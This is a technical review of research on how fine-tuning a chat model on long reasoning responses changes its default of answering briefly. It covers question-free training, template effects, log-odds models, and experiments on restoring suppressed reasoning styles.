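After training on the responses alone, the model still reasoned briefly more than half the time. Restoring the question in 1% of the examples eliminated most of the brief reasoning.

Neither the paper's text nor the conference slides by Liu and colleagues, which describe the same design, name the model or training set. This makes the smaller share, 0.1%, hard to interpret. In s1.1, 0.1% of the examples is one example and 1% is ten. In LIMO, 0.1% is less than one example and 1% is about eight. In Bespoke-Stratos, 0.1% is 17 examples and 1% is 170.

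If the training set was s1.1, the drop from over 50% to 41% came from one question and could easily be due to chance in the choice of question or in the training run. The drop from 41% to 13% is too large to dismiss this way. It also took surprisingly little training. The standard recipe of Liu and colleagues makes six passes over the data and, for 7B models, processes eight examples at a time. On s1.1 that comes to 750 weight updates, at most 60 of which would include any of the ten examples with a question.

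The experiment rules out one simple alternative, that training on long responses makes a model reason at length whatever comes before them. It also shows that leaving out short responses isn't enough to remove the default, because the question-free training set had none either.

But ten questions are very few for learning a general mapping from questions to long responses. It seems more likely that the model learned something simpler, such as to start its replies to chat prompts in the new style. If so, the content of the questions might hardly matter.

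A useful test would be to fine-tune on the ten pairs without the other 990 responses. Fan and colleagues got much longer answers on GSM8K after fine-tuning on only 50 pairs, so a few pairs might be enough by themselves. Alternatively, the responses without questions might teach the model the long style, while the pairs teach it to use that style when answering chat prompts.

### Two modes and a shift in the odds

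Liu and colleagues took their hypothesis from *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024). In this theory, a model's response depends on which task the model infers from the prompt and how well it can perform that task. Fine-tuning shifts the inference towards the tasks in the new training data. The model can then seem to have lost an ability when it has only stopped treating the prompt as a request for that ability.

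Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) had already used the idea that models infer a task from the prompt to explain how they learn from a few examples in it. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, they suggested that pretraining teaches a model to infer what kind of document it is in, because that helps it predict the next token. Given several examples of one task, the model infers what they have in common in the same way.

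For long and short reasoning, the theory can be written as a mixture of two modes:

$$P(r \mid x) = \pi(x)\,P_{\text{long}}(r \mid x) + \bigl(1-\pi(x)\bigr)\,P_{\text{short}}(r \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the whole prompt, $r$ is the response, and $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the model uses the long mode. Fine-tuning could change what each mode produces, but Override concerns the choice between them. If fine-tuning pushes every prompt equally far towards the long mode, then

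$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(x)}{1-\pi_{\text{new}}(x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(x)}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}(x)} + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the same for all questions. The quantity on each side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose the original model uses the long mode for 1% of its answers to some question. The odds are 1 to 99, and the log-odds are −4.6. A shift of 6.9 brings the log-odds to 2.3, which means odds of about 10 to 1, so the model now uses the long mode about 91% of the time.

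The effect of a shared shift depends on where each question starts:

| Long mode before | After a shift of 4.6 | After a shift of 6.9 | After a shift of 9.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (an easy question) | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 10% (a hard question) | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |

With the largest shift, the model reasons at length about nearly everything. With the smallest, it answers the easy question briefly and the hard one at length, although the shift is the same for both questions. A model trained without questions could therefore look selective just because its shift was smaller. Ordinary SFT might produce the same selectivity if stopped early or run with a lower learning rate, and in that case the pairing would have no special role.

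The mixing experiment can be used to estimate how much the responses and the questions each contribute. If the original model used the long mode on 1% of the test questions, and training on responses alone raised this to 40%, that is a shift of 4.2 in log-odds. (Both figures are guesses, though the second has to be below 50%.) Restoring 1% of the questions then raised the share of long reasoning to 87%, a further shift of 2.3. So the responses may account for more of the change than the questions do, even though restoring the questions turned a model that was usually brief into one that seldom was. This comparison is rough, because averages over many questions don't convert exactly into log-odds.

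*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that a shared shift can describe a real model. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer yes-or-no questions about what it would say, and tried to move it towards personas such as a narcissist. They did this both by putting up to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt and by steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activations.

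In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, the log-odds of the persona are the sum of a starting value, a term that grows with the number of examples, and a steering term that doesn't depend on the prompt. Averaged over five personas, the equation's predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Near the tipping point, a small change in the examples or the steering could switch the behaviour abruptly, much as a few extra questions did in the mixing experiment. However, they didn't study fine-tuning, so their results don't show that it also produces a shared shift.

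The mixture also assumes that the model picks one mode for the whole response, but a model trained without questions switches partway through in an example from Liu and colleagues. Given a problem about a morning walk, it starts with numbered steps, like any chat model. It makes a mistake in a quadratic equation, finds that the square root isn't a whole number, and only then writes "wait" and starts checking its work. If a switch can happen at any step, solutions with more steps have more chances to switch. With a 5% chance at each step, a 4-step solution would turn long 19% of the time and a 20-step solution 64% of the time, even if the model couldn't detect how hard a problem was.

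### The first words of the response

Given the loss, the question probably matters most at the start of a response. Without the question, the model has to predict each token from the response so far alone, so at the first token it has no information about the problem. Several hundred tokens in, a long response has usually restated the problem, and the model can recover much of the missing information from the response. The question therefore probably makes little difference when training raises the probability of a "wait" at token 2,000.

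Question-free training may therefore mainly fail to teach the step from a chat prompt to the opening words of a long response. A model trained on pairs learns to open in the teacher's style as soon as the user's message ends, while a model trained on responses alone learns to open that way when there is no user message. When the latter gets a real chat prompt, it opens as it did before training and starts checking its work later if something goes wrong, as in the problem about the walk.

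This would explain why so few pairs are enough. An opening is only a few tokens long, and if the long responses start similarly, the model could learn the opening from ten examples. This is only a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by making the model trained on pairs begin its answers with the original model's usual first sentence and seeing whether it then stays brief.

### The chat template goes with the question

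Liu and colleagues report in their appendix that they removed "all system prefixes" from the template along with the question. In the notes to their code, they describe a new template as the key modification. In testing, however, the model gets a system prompt with instructions to reason step by step and put its answer in a box, then the question, then its turn to reply.

The fine-tuning data for a model trained on pairs therefore contains many long responses after prompts that look like the test prompt, while the data for a model trained on responses alone may contain none. The second model could keep answering briefly because the test prompt is unlike anything in its fine-tuning data, even if that data included the questions. The mixing experiment probably has the same problem, since the examples that kept their questions presumably kept the template too.

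Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that changing the template can preserve a model's old behaviour, in this case refusing harmful requests, even when the questions stay in the training data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K problems and solutions using five different templates, and tested each model with all five. They measured how often the models failed to refuse 400 harmful requests, counting only the responses that GPT-4 rated as most harmful.

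| Template in training | Template in testing | GSM8K accuracy | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | Chat markers | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| Chat markers | Chat markers | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Plain text | Chat markers | 31.9% | 7.8% |
| None (original model) | Chat markers and safety prompt | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Chat markers and safety prompt | Chat markers and safety prompt | 33.5% | 18.1% |
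| Chat markers | Chat markers and safety prompt | 30.0% | 1.1% |
| Plain text | Chat markers and safety prompt | 23.8% | 0.4% |

The third row is the closest to question-free training, because the model was trained without chat markers and then tested with them. It kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics and a little more of its caution. The effect is much stronger with the safety prompt, a system prompt that tells the model to be helpful and safe. A model trained with this prompt answered 18.1% of the harmful requests, whereas one trained with the chat markers alone answered 1.1% and lost only a few points in mathematics.

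All of these models were trained on questions paired with solutions, but with different prompt templates. Testing with a different template from the one used in training was often enough to preserve much of the old behaviour. However, that behaviour was refusing harmful requests, which isn't the same as answering briefly, and the safety prompt also includes an instruction to refuse them. The new skill doesn't always carry over to a different template either. After training with the other plain-text template, the model scored 34.0% on GSM8K with that template but only 21.3% with chat markers, hardly better than before training.

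Liu and colleagues don't make clear whether the marker that opens the reply also disappeared, so we can't tell how large the mismatch was. If the marker stayed, the model did learn to link it with long reasoning, and the mismatch is smaller than it looks.

### Models that learned from responses alone

Liu and colleagues argue that their method amounts to SFT with an empty question. They say a non-empty question won't trigger long reasoning because the model never learns what to do with a particular question. Their results don't quite fit this, because the model trained on responses alone still reasoned at length on a large minority of the test questions. They explain those cases by saying the model has learned to check itself when it is unsure.

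Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) raise a stronger objection in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned two pretrained models that had not been instruction-tuned on the 1,030 responses in LIMA, a dataset of varied requests with good answers. They kept the chat template but left the user's request blank. Then they gave the models real requests and used a language model to judge the answers against those of a model trained on the full pairs. Equally good models would each win 50% of the time.

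| Model | Win rate before training | Win rate after training on responses alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4% | 43.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 4.7% | 43.7% |

Training with an empty request thus led the models to mostly answer real requests, whereas before they had tended to continue the text. If leaving out the question preserved a model's old habits in general, the habit of continuing the text should have survived too.

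The meaning of the template's markers made little difference. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced the labels for user and assistant with "A" and "B", Llama-2-7B still won 41.8% of the time. They also checked whether the models responded well only because some training responses begin by rephrasing the request, which would reveal the missing request. Fewer than 10% of the responses do this, and removing the rephrasing barely changed OLMo's result.

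Their explanation is that pretrained models can already match answers to requests. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B gave the right response a higher probability than a response to some other request 80.4% of the time. After instruction tuning the figure was 77.4%, so the training hadn't improved this ability. The pretrained model gave proper answers too low a probability, and training on responses raised it.

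An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, got a similar result with four other pretrained models. They removed the request and the user-turn marker from the training examples, keeping only the response and the marker that opens it. Human raters found 4% of the untuned Mistral-7B's answers acceptable, compared with 95% after it was trained on the responses from the Alpaca dataset.

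These experiments don't refute premise 3, because a pretrained model is easier to change than a chat model. Instruction tuning trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer chat prompts with a direct solution, whereas Llama-2-7B started with no such habit. But the experiments do suggest that if Qwen were trained on long responses with the template in place and the question empty, it would probably reason at length much more often than it does after training with no template. If so, a good part of the effect that Liu and colleagues attribute to removing the question comes from removing the template.

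Hewitt and colleagues also found that training on pairs doesn't always spread the new style to other tasks. They fine-tuned the same two models on pairs from a single narrow task, such as poems with their titles or GSM8K problems with their solutions. Llama-2-7B trained on poems answered other kinds of request in ordinary prose, and won 22.9% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model. The version trained on GSM8K used that dataset's format for questions that resembled GSM8K. On most other questions, it kept only the habit of ending with four hash signs and a number.

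The exception was the models trained on chess games, which responded to almost any request with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all chess games begin in one of a few ways. If long responses from R1 also begin in a few stock ways, models trained on them might behave more like the chess models than the poetry models.

These results make it less likely that training on pairs alone causes indiscriminate long reasoning. A model trained on pairs can limit the new style to questions like those in training. GSM8K and MATH500 questions are quite close to those in s1.1 and LIMO, so even a model that limits the style this way would probably reason at length on them. Law questions would be a better test.

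### Training sets with only one kind of response

Both s1.1 and LIMO leave out easy questions with short answers. The mixing experiment shows that this omission isn't enough to cause Override, but it may still be necessary. A refusal experiment by An and colleagues is relevant because refusing, like long reasoning, is the right response to some prompts and a nuisance on others.

They mixed 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary responses and trained models both with and without the matching requests. They then tested the models on unsafe requests and on harmless ones with similar wording, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. For Gemma-2-9B with Alpaca responses, the results were:

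| Training | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, no refusals | 32% | 7% |
| Pairs, 500 refusals | 92% | 28% |
| Responses only, no refusals | 42% | 17% |
| Responses only, 500 refusals | 88% | 32% |

The model trained on responses alone still refused mostly the right requests, even though its training data never paired a refusal with the request that prompted it. This suggests that question-free training can teach a model both a new kind of response and when to use it. But adding 500 refusals to the LIMA responses had little effect on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, which refused 24% of unsafe requests without them and 25% with them.

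The model that trained on pairs is more relevant to premise 3. Its training set linked 500 requests to refusals, but the model didn't start refusing everything. It was about as selective as the model that trained on responses alone, presumably because the other 1,000 examples showed it how to handle ordinary requests. Pairing therefore did not make the model indiscriminate when the training set contained both kinds of response.

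Override most plausibly needs both training on long responses that follow prompts and a training set that lacks short responses to similar prompts. If so, the pairing is a cause in the sense that removing it helps, but the selection of the data is equally a cause.

Repetition could also contribute. Six passes over 1,000 examples give a model ample opportunity to memorize them, and it may memorize a response more easily when the same distinctive question always precedes that response. But repetition can't explain the whole difference, because Liu and colleagues used the same number of passes with and without questions. In another experiment, they made 50 passes over only 100 responses to ten questions, and report that the model trained without questions kept its short style.

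### Mismatched questions and answers

Liu and colleagues also tested how their method copes with bad data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four versions of LIMO and measured accuracy on MATH500:

1. The original data.
2. Responses with numerical errors in the last steps, so that they reach a wrong answer.
3. Responses with about half of the text cut away.
4. Complete responses, each attached to a question from another example.

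Ordinary SFT fell from 76.5% on the original data to 0.4% on the mismatched pairs. Training without questions reached 78.6% on both datasets. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that their method is remarkably robust to noise.

The result for mismatched pairs, however, doesn't show that the method resists noise. The method deletes the questions before training, so the model sees exactly the same responses whether or not the questions were shuffled, and the second result just repeats the first. This might still be useful to an engineer with a badly scrambled dataset. Liu and colleagues say that accuracy also held up with wrong answers and missing text, which is better evidence of robustness because those errors do reach the model.

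The collapse of ordinary SFT to 0.4% is hardly surprising. The mismatched data train a model to solve a different problem from the one in the prompt, and a model that learned this well would get almost everything wrong. The score shows that SFT on 817 pairs can change how a model relates its response to the question. But the model might still be reasoning well about the wrong problem, so the score doesn't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that it has lost its reasoning abilities.

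The test would be more informative about premise 3 if it also measured style. If the model trained on mismatched pairs also reasons at length about everything, then Override works with any question in the right place, whether or not it matches the response. That would be evidence against the idea that the model learns to map particular questions to long responses, and for the simpler idea that it learns how to start a reply to a chat prompt.

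### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The obvious experiment is to vary the question and the template separately. One would train the same chat model on the same long responses under four conditions, then give it easy questions in the normal chat format. If only one of the two matters, the predictions are:

| What comes before the response in training | If the question is the cause | If the template is the cause |
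|---|---|---|
| Template and question (ordinary SFT) | Long | Long |
| Template with an empty question | Short | Long |
| Question without the template | Long | Short |
| Neither (question-free fine-tuning) | Short | Short |

The mixing experiment compares only the first row with the last, and both explanations predict the same result for that comparison. Testing the two middle rows would distinguish between them.

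Earlier experiments partly match both middle rows. Hewitt and colleagues trained models with the template and an empty question, and the new behaviour also appeared on real questions. Lyu and colleagues trained models on plain-text questions without chat markers, and somewhat more of the old behaviour survived when they tested with the markers. Both results suggest that the template is at least part of the cause. But the first comes from pretrained models, which had no default chat behaviour to lose, the second concerns refusals, and neither involves long reasoning.

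A fifth condition would keep the template but replace the question with an unrelated sentence. If that also made the model reason at length, the presence of a user message would matter more than its content. Two more comparisons would test the other explanations. The first would use an ordinary SFT run, stopped once the model uses long reasoning as often as the question-free model does. If it is equally selective, the size of the shift explains the selectivity. The second would compare one pass over 6,000 different pairs with six passes over 1,000 to show how much repetition adds.

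Part of this can be tested without training, because Liu and colleagues have released their question-free models in both sizes, trained on s1.1 and on LIMO. Anyone could give these models easy questions, such as grade-school sums, as plain text without the chat markers or system prompt, and count how often they write "wait". If the models still answer briefly, the template probably wasn't what preserved that habit. If they reason at length, the habit depended on the template. The original Qwen models would need the same test for comparison, since they might also behave differently without their usual markers.

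## Whether the old default is erased or only no longer chosen

A fine-tuned model that writes 1,700 tokens about a grade-school sum may have lost the ability to solve it in a few lines, or it may still have the ability and not use it. The term Override suggests that the ability is gone, but the task-inference theory behind the term suggests that it is only unused. This matters to developers because they would have to teach a lost ability again, but might bring back an unused one with a different prompt or a few training steps.

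### Three kinds of loss

A default is a tendency, so a model that now reasons at length about everything has lost its default of answering briefly. But it may still be able to solve easy problems correctly in the short style.

The ability to answer briefly is erased if the model can no longer write good short solutions under any prompt. It is no longer chosen if the model can still write them but ordinary prompts don't lead to them. It is masked if the model reasons at length only when the prompt contains a particular cue, and otherwise still answers briefly. Masking could easily happen with Bespoke-Stratos, because a model trained on it might reason at length only when given a system prompt like the dataset's.

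In the two-mode mixture, erasure damages $P_{\text{short}}$, the short mode itself. An unchosen default leaves $P_{\text{short}}$ intact, but $\pi(x)$, the probability of the long mode, is close to 1 for ordinary prompts. With masking, $\pi(x)$ is close to 1 only for prompts that contain the cue. The three cases lead to different predictions about recovery:

| If the short style is | Removing the cue from the prompt | Starting the response in the short style | Training on a few short responses |
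|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | Brief again | Brief and accurate | Brief again, but unnecessary |
| Unchosen | Still long | Brief and accurate | Brief again quickly, even if the examples are about something else |
| Erased | Still long | Long, or brief and often wrong | Slow, as for a model that never had the habit |

A real model can fall between these cases, for example if fine-tuning makes the short mode rare and also damages it slightly.

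### Closing the thinking block in advance

Many reasoning models put their long reasoning in a thinking block, between an opening and closing marker, and then write a shorter solution for the user. Because a model only continues existing text, a developer can write the start of the response and let the model continue it. Researchers call this prefilling.

Ma, He and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, 2025) used prefilling to skip the long reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They started each response with a closed thinking block containing only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." They compared these responses with the model's normal ones on seven benchmarks of competition mathematics, programming and formal theorem proving.

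With the block closed, the model used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens than with its full reasoning. It was about as accurate on the two theorem-proving benchmarks. On the other five, it was less accurate when given one attempt per problem, but it caught up when given many attempts and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right.

In one of the paper's headline results, with a limit of 700 tokens, the model scored 51.3% on the 2023 AMC, another American competition, when the block was closed, and 28.9% with normal reasoning. The gap is less impressive than it looks because normal reasoning probably seldom finishes within 700 tokens, and the software forces a final answer when it doesn't. The comparison is therefore mostly between complete short solutions and long ones that were cut off. With about 3,500 tokens, normal reasoning was more accurate on a single attempt.

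These benchmarks are all hard, but *AdaptThink* (2025) also covers easier questions. It uses a simpler version of the method, in which the response starts with the closing marker, so the reasoning block is actually empty. On easier questions, skipping the reasoning could improve accuracy as well as reduce compute.

A model can still answer briefly and well after SFT on long responses, but it is less clear that these brief answers are its old default. R1's responses have a final solution after the thinking block, so distillation also trained the model to write a direct solution after the closing marker. It may have learned to answer briefly from that training.

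Even with the block closed, the distilled model did much better than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the AIME and on theorem proving, so it wasn't just going back to the chat model's answers. The distilled model may also have had no chat default to go back to, since Ma and colleagues name Qwen-32B as its starting point, and Lee and colleagues' account agrees.

Closing the block doesn't always prevent reasoning, either. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it hardly reduced the number of tokens. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) describes models that recover their reasoning steps after a prefix suppresses the explicit reasoning. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models may also reason when the prompt tells them to go straight to the answer.

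In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether six widely used models wrote at least one step of inference before each final answer. With its thinking mode switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still did so in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. This doesn't show that the model failed to go back to brief answers, because a single line of arithmetic counts as inference here. A chat model's short default answer is also a worked solution, so it would count as well.

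When Lei and colleagues insisted on the answer alone, about 40% of responses to open-ended questions contained nothing else, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. A prompt that allows less text than the old default is therefore a poor test of whether the default survives, because a wrong answer may only mean that the model needed a few lines of working.

### Reasoning models that stop reasoning

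The opposite experiment takes a model that reasons at length and fine-tunes it on short responses. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, did this with four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B, Nemotron-7B and Llama-R1-8B, which DeepSeek distilled from R1. They trained each model for three passes over 2,674 chemistry questions, paired with responses that gave an explanation and an answer but no thinking block. They used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

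They then measured how often the model produced a complete, non-empty thinking block, and how accurate it was when it did. Accuracy in these responses should fall if fine-tuning damages the ability to reason, but stay about the same if the model only reasons less often. The table gives results on 256 GSM8K questions, before and after fine-tuning, with each model's usual format for responses without reasoning.

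| Model | Responses with complete reasoning | Accuracy overall | Accuracy with complete reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.4% → 60.2% | 95.3% → 79.5% | 96.8% → 98.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 99.6% → 44.9% | 96.5% → 41.4% | 96.9% → 92.2% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 93.8% → 58.6% | 85.9% → 69.9% | 89.2% → 76.0% |
| Nemotron-7B | 100% → 99.4% | 94.5% → 92.4% | 94.5% → 92.5% |

Qwen3-8B is the best example of a model that still has an ability but uses it less. Twist and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini check 100 of Qwen3-8B's complete reasoning traces from before fine-tuning and 100 from after, and it judged 94 correct before and 92 after. However, Qwen3-8B may have gone on reasoning mainly about the questions it found easier, which would keep the last column high.

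The other 40% of Qwen3-8B's responses include about 22% with an empty thinking block and 18% that began reasoning but never closed the block. These two failures probably had very different effects on accuracy. Olmo-3-7B's overall accuracy matches the contribution from its complete responses alone (44.9% of 92.2% is 41.4%), so its unfinished responses added nothing to its accuracy. If the same is true of Qwen3-8B, it got about 93% right when it skipped the reasoning, and nearly all of its lost accuracy came from unfinished reasoning.

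In more than half of its GSM8K responses, Olmo-3-7B started to reason but stopped before the end of the thinking block, almost always well short of the token limit. Its problem was therefore failing to finish reasoning rather than choosing to skip it. Llama-R1-8B, by contrast, still reasoned in 100% of its GSM8K responses when the training examples included an empty thinking block, but its accuracy fell to 70.1%.

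Fine-tuning can change a model's default style in one subject and hardly affect it in another. After ordinary training on question-answer pairs, Nemotron-7B's rate of complete reasoning on chemistry questions fell from 73% to 0%, but it still reasoned about nearly every GSM8K question. In a separate run, Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics problems with short answers stopped reasoning about chemistry as well, so how far a new default spreads depends on the model and the data.

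Twist and colleagues also tested a remedy called loss masking, which is unrelated to a masked default. They put an empty thinking block in each training response but excluded its tokens from the loss. The model still learned the chemistry answers, but it was no longer trained to open a block and close it straight away.

With loss masking, Qwen3-8B reasoned in 99.8% of its GSM8K responses and 81.4% of its chemistry responses, compared with 60.2% and 0% without it. But it learned less chemistry, reaching 42.8% accuracy instead of 54.1%. Masking didn't help Olmo-3-7B on GSM8K, where the model reasoned completely 69.3% of the time, compared with 79.7% when trained on the same empty blocks without masking.

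The Qwen3-8B result is good evidence that a few tokens at the start of a response can set the default. It also fits the conjecture that training on pairs mainly teaches a model how to begin its responses. An equivalent remedy for long responses would keep the questions but leave the first sentence or so of each response out of the loss. If the model then stayed brief on easy questions, developers might not need to remove the questions.

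### Bringing the reasoning back

In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) tried to restore reasoning that later training had suppressed. Sheikh initially set out to test a different question, whether training on the same solutions many times makes reasoning fragile. Muennighoff and colleagues trained on their dataset five times, and Ye and colleagues trained on theirs 15 times.

Sheikh used Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a pretrained model that already solved 94.7% of 221 MATH500 problems when it reasoned. Three copies then trained on the model's own correct solutions to other problems, with 140 updates of 32 examples each:

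- The drilled model saw 579 solutions, each about eight times.
- The once-trained model saw 4,480 different solutions once each.
- The fresh-solution model saw the drilled model's 579 problems equally often, but with a different correct solution each time.

The third copy separates the effect of repeating texts from the effect of having few problems. Sheikh then trained each copy further on material that didn't teach it to solve mathematics problems. Each kind of later training in the table starts from the models in the first row.

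| Later training | Drilled | Once-trained | Fresh solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| One pass over everyday instructions | 86.0% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 20 updates on instructions at triple the learning rate | 59.3% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| 20 updates on puzzles with bare answers at triple the learning rate | 22.5% | 94.8% | 94.2% |

Only the model trained repeatedly on the same texts lost accuracy, so the repetition caused the loss. When the texts were long solutions from a stronger model, which is closer to how s1.1 and LIMO work, that model's accuracy fell to 33.7% and 1.1% in the two harsher tests. The size of the loss varied a lot from run to run, but the model trained on repeated texts always did worse.

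These are forced accuracies, meaning that Sheikh opened the thinking block for the model. In free accuracy, the model starts the response itself. After the harsher instruction training, none of the three models opened a thinking block without help, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. Yet the once-trained model solved 94.7% when Sheikh opened the block for it. This model had stopped starting to reason on its own, but the right opening was enough to restore its reasoning in full.

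The drilled model was harder to diagnose, because opening the block didn't restore its accuracy. After the training on bare answers, half of its responses were about 100 tokens or shorter, and nearly all of them ended inside the thinking block. Sheikh appended "Wait" up to eight times when a response ended too early. This recovered 41% of the drilled model's extra loss after the instruction training but only 6.5% after the bare answers. The result counted as a loss of competence by a criterion Sheikh had set in advance.

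Retraining led to the opposite conclusion. A single update on 32 solutions to new problems raised the drilled model from 59.3% to 84.7%. After five updates, or 160 solutions, it had closed 98% of the gap to the once-trained model. Those solutions might have retaught it some mathematics, so Sheikh also trained it on responses to ordinary chat requests that included reasoning before the answer but almost no mathematics. Twenty updates on these responses closed 97% to 98% of the gap.

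So an ability can survive even when better openings and repeated nudges fail to bring it out. If a fine-tuned model answered easy questions badly when forced to be brief, that would not show it had lost the ability.

Preventing most of the drilled model's extra loss also took little data. In a milder version of the instruction training, the drilled model lost 13.1 points more than the once-trained one. When Sheikh filled 6.25% of each batch with the original solutions, the difference fell to 1.1 points.

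There are limits to how far this result generalizes. Sheikh used LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, so recovery might be slower after full fine-tuning. The model could also solve these problems before any of the training. To test a new skill, Sheikh taught it to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens, which it could almost never do at first. The harsher instruction training then wiped out the skill in all three models. If older abilities survive further training better, the ability to write short solutions should be among the more durable ones, because a chat model had it before it was trained on the long responses.

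### Evidence from inside the models

Another approach is to look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text, and steer the model by adding a fixed vector to them.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) made steering vectors for three of DeepSeek's distilled models in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. They had GPT-4o label the sentences in 500 responses by function, such as backtracking or expressing uncertainty. To get the vector for backtracking, they averaged the activations around the backtracking sentences and subtracted the overall average. On 50 new tasks, adding the vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

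Subtraction therefore reduces a main feature of long reasoning without any retraining. But a distilled model that backtracks less hasn't necessarily returned to its old way of solving problems. The study measured how often the behaviours occurred, not whether the answers were right.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, asked where backtracking comes from. They compared Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained model, with the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1:

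1. The distilled model wrote 300 responses, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked.
2. Both models read the same responses, and the researchers recorded each model's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack.
3. For each model, they subtracted the average activations from those recorded before backtracking, which gave two steering vectors.
4. They added each vector to each model and counted how often it wrote "wait" or "hmm".

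The pretrained model's vector made the distilled model backtrack about as much as the distilled model's own vector did. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). But neither vector made the pretrained model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model already represented something relevant and that fine-tuning connected it to a new behaviour. They studied only one pair of models, and their vector is only part of the mechanism, since the distilled model sometimes backtracked when that direction was absent.

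Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce a reasoning model's performance by steering the pretrained model it came from. They sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories by its activations. For each category, they trained a vector that pushed the pretrained model towards the token the reasoning model would have produced. The pretrained model then wrote the solutions. Wherever the reasoning model would have produced a different token, its activations determined which vector to add.

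An abstract of the October 2025 version, on the website of the research training programme MATS, reports that this recovered up to 91% of the gap between the two models while steering only 12% of the tokens. This suggested that reasoning training mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. The 2026 version covers more models and finds that the result depends on how the reasoning model was trained:

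| 32B reasoning model | Benchmark | Pretrained model | With steering | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| SFT on R1's responses | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| SFT on R1's responses | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across all sizes and benchmarks, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning and 11% for those trained by SFT. The SFT figure includes QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training; the four distilled models alone average about 8.5%. Venhoff and colleagues take this to mean that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use existing mechanisms, while SFT on a teacher's responses also installs new ones. They add that their vectors may have failed to capture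 what SFT changed.

Because this report is about supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the October 2025 result is much weaker evidence than it first appeared that training only changes which style the model chooses. However, a model can gain new mechanisms for long reasoning without losing the ones behind short answers. All three steering studies examine where long reasoning comes from, and none tests whether the short style is still intact. DeepSeek's distilled models were also trained on far more data than s1.1 contains, so a model trained on s1.1 may have changed much less.

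*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* gives some evidence that which approach a model selects still matters a great deal. It compares a small pretrained model with a stronger reasoning model word by word and finds that about 8% of the words account for most of the difference in performance. These words tend to come very early, when the model is choosing how to approach the problem. If the choice between short and long reasoning also depends on a few early words, it might be fairly easy to reverse.

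### Testing recovery directly

The experiments with short responses show that recent training can set a model's default and that the change can be easy to undo. The same may well be true when long responses displace short ones, but the two directions differ. To skip a thinking block, a model only has to change a few tokens at the start. Training on long responses also teaches it to continue at every point where it used to stop. A model could therefore begin in the short style and still drift into checking its work. Liu and colleagues' recipe for s1.1 also involves more updates, 750 compared with at most 267 for the later training in Sheikh's main experiments.

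A direct test would fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on s1.1 in the ordinary way and then try to get the short default back. It should update all of the weights, because with LoRA one could restore the default simply by removing the added matrices. For the same reason, merging would not be a fair test. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) describes how to shorten responses by keeping only part of the weight change from reasoning training:

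$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\,(\theta_r - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model's weights, $\theta_r$ is the reasoning model's weights, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of the change to keep, which the method sets separately for each layer. At $\lambda = 0$ the merged model is the original model, so a merged model's short answers may come from the original weights rather than from anything that survived in the reasoning model's weights.

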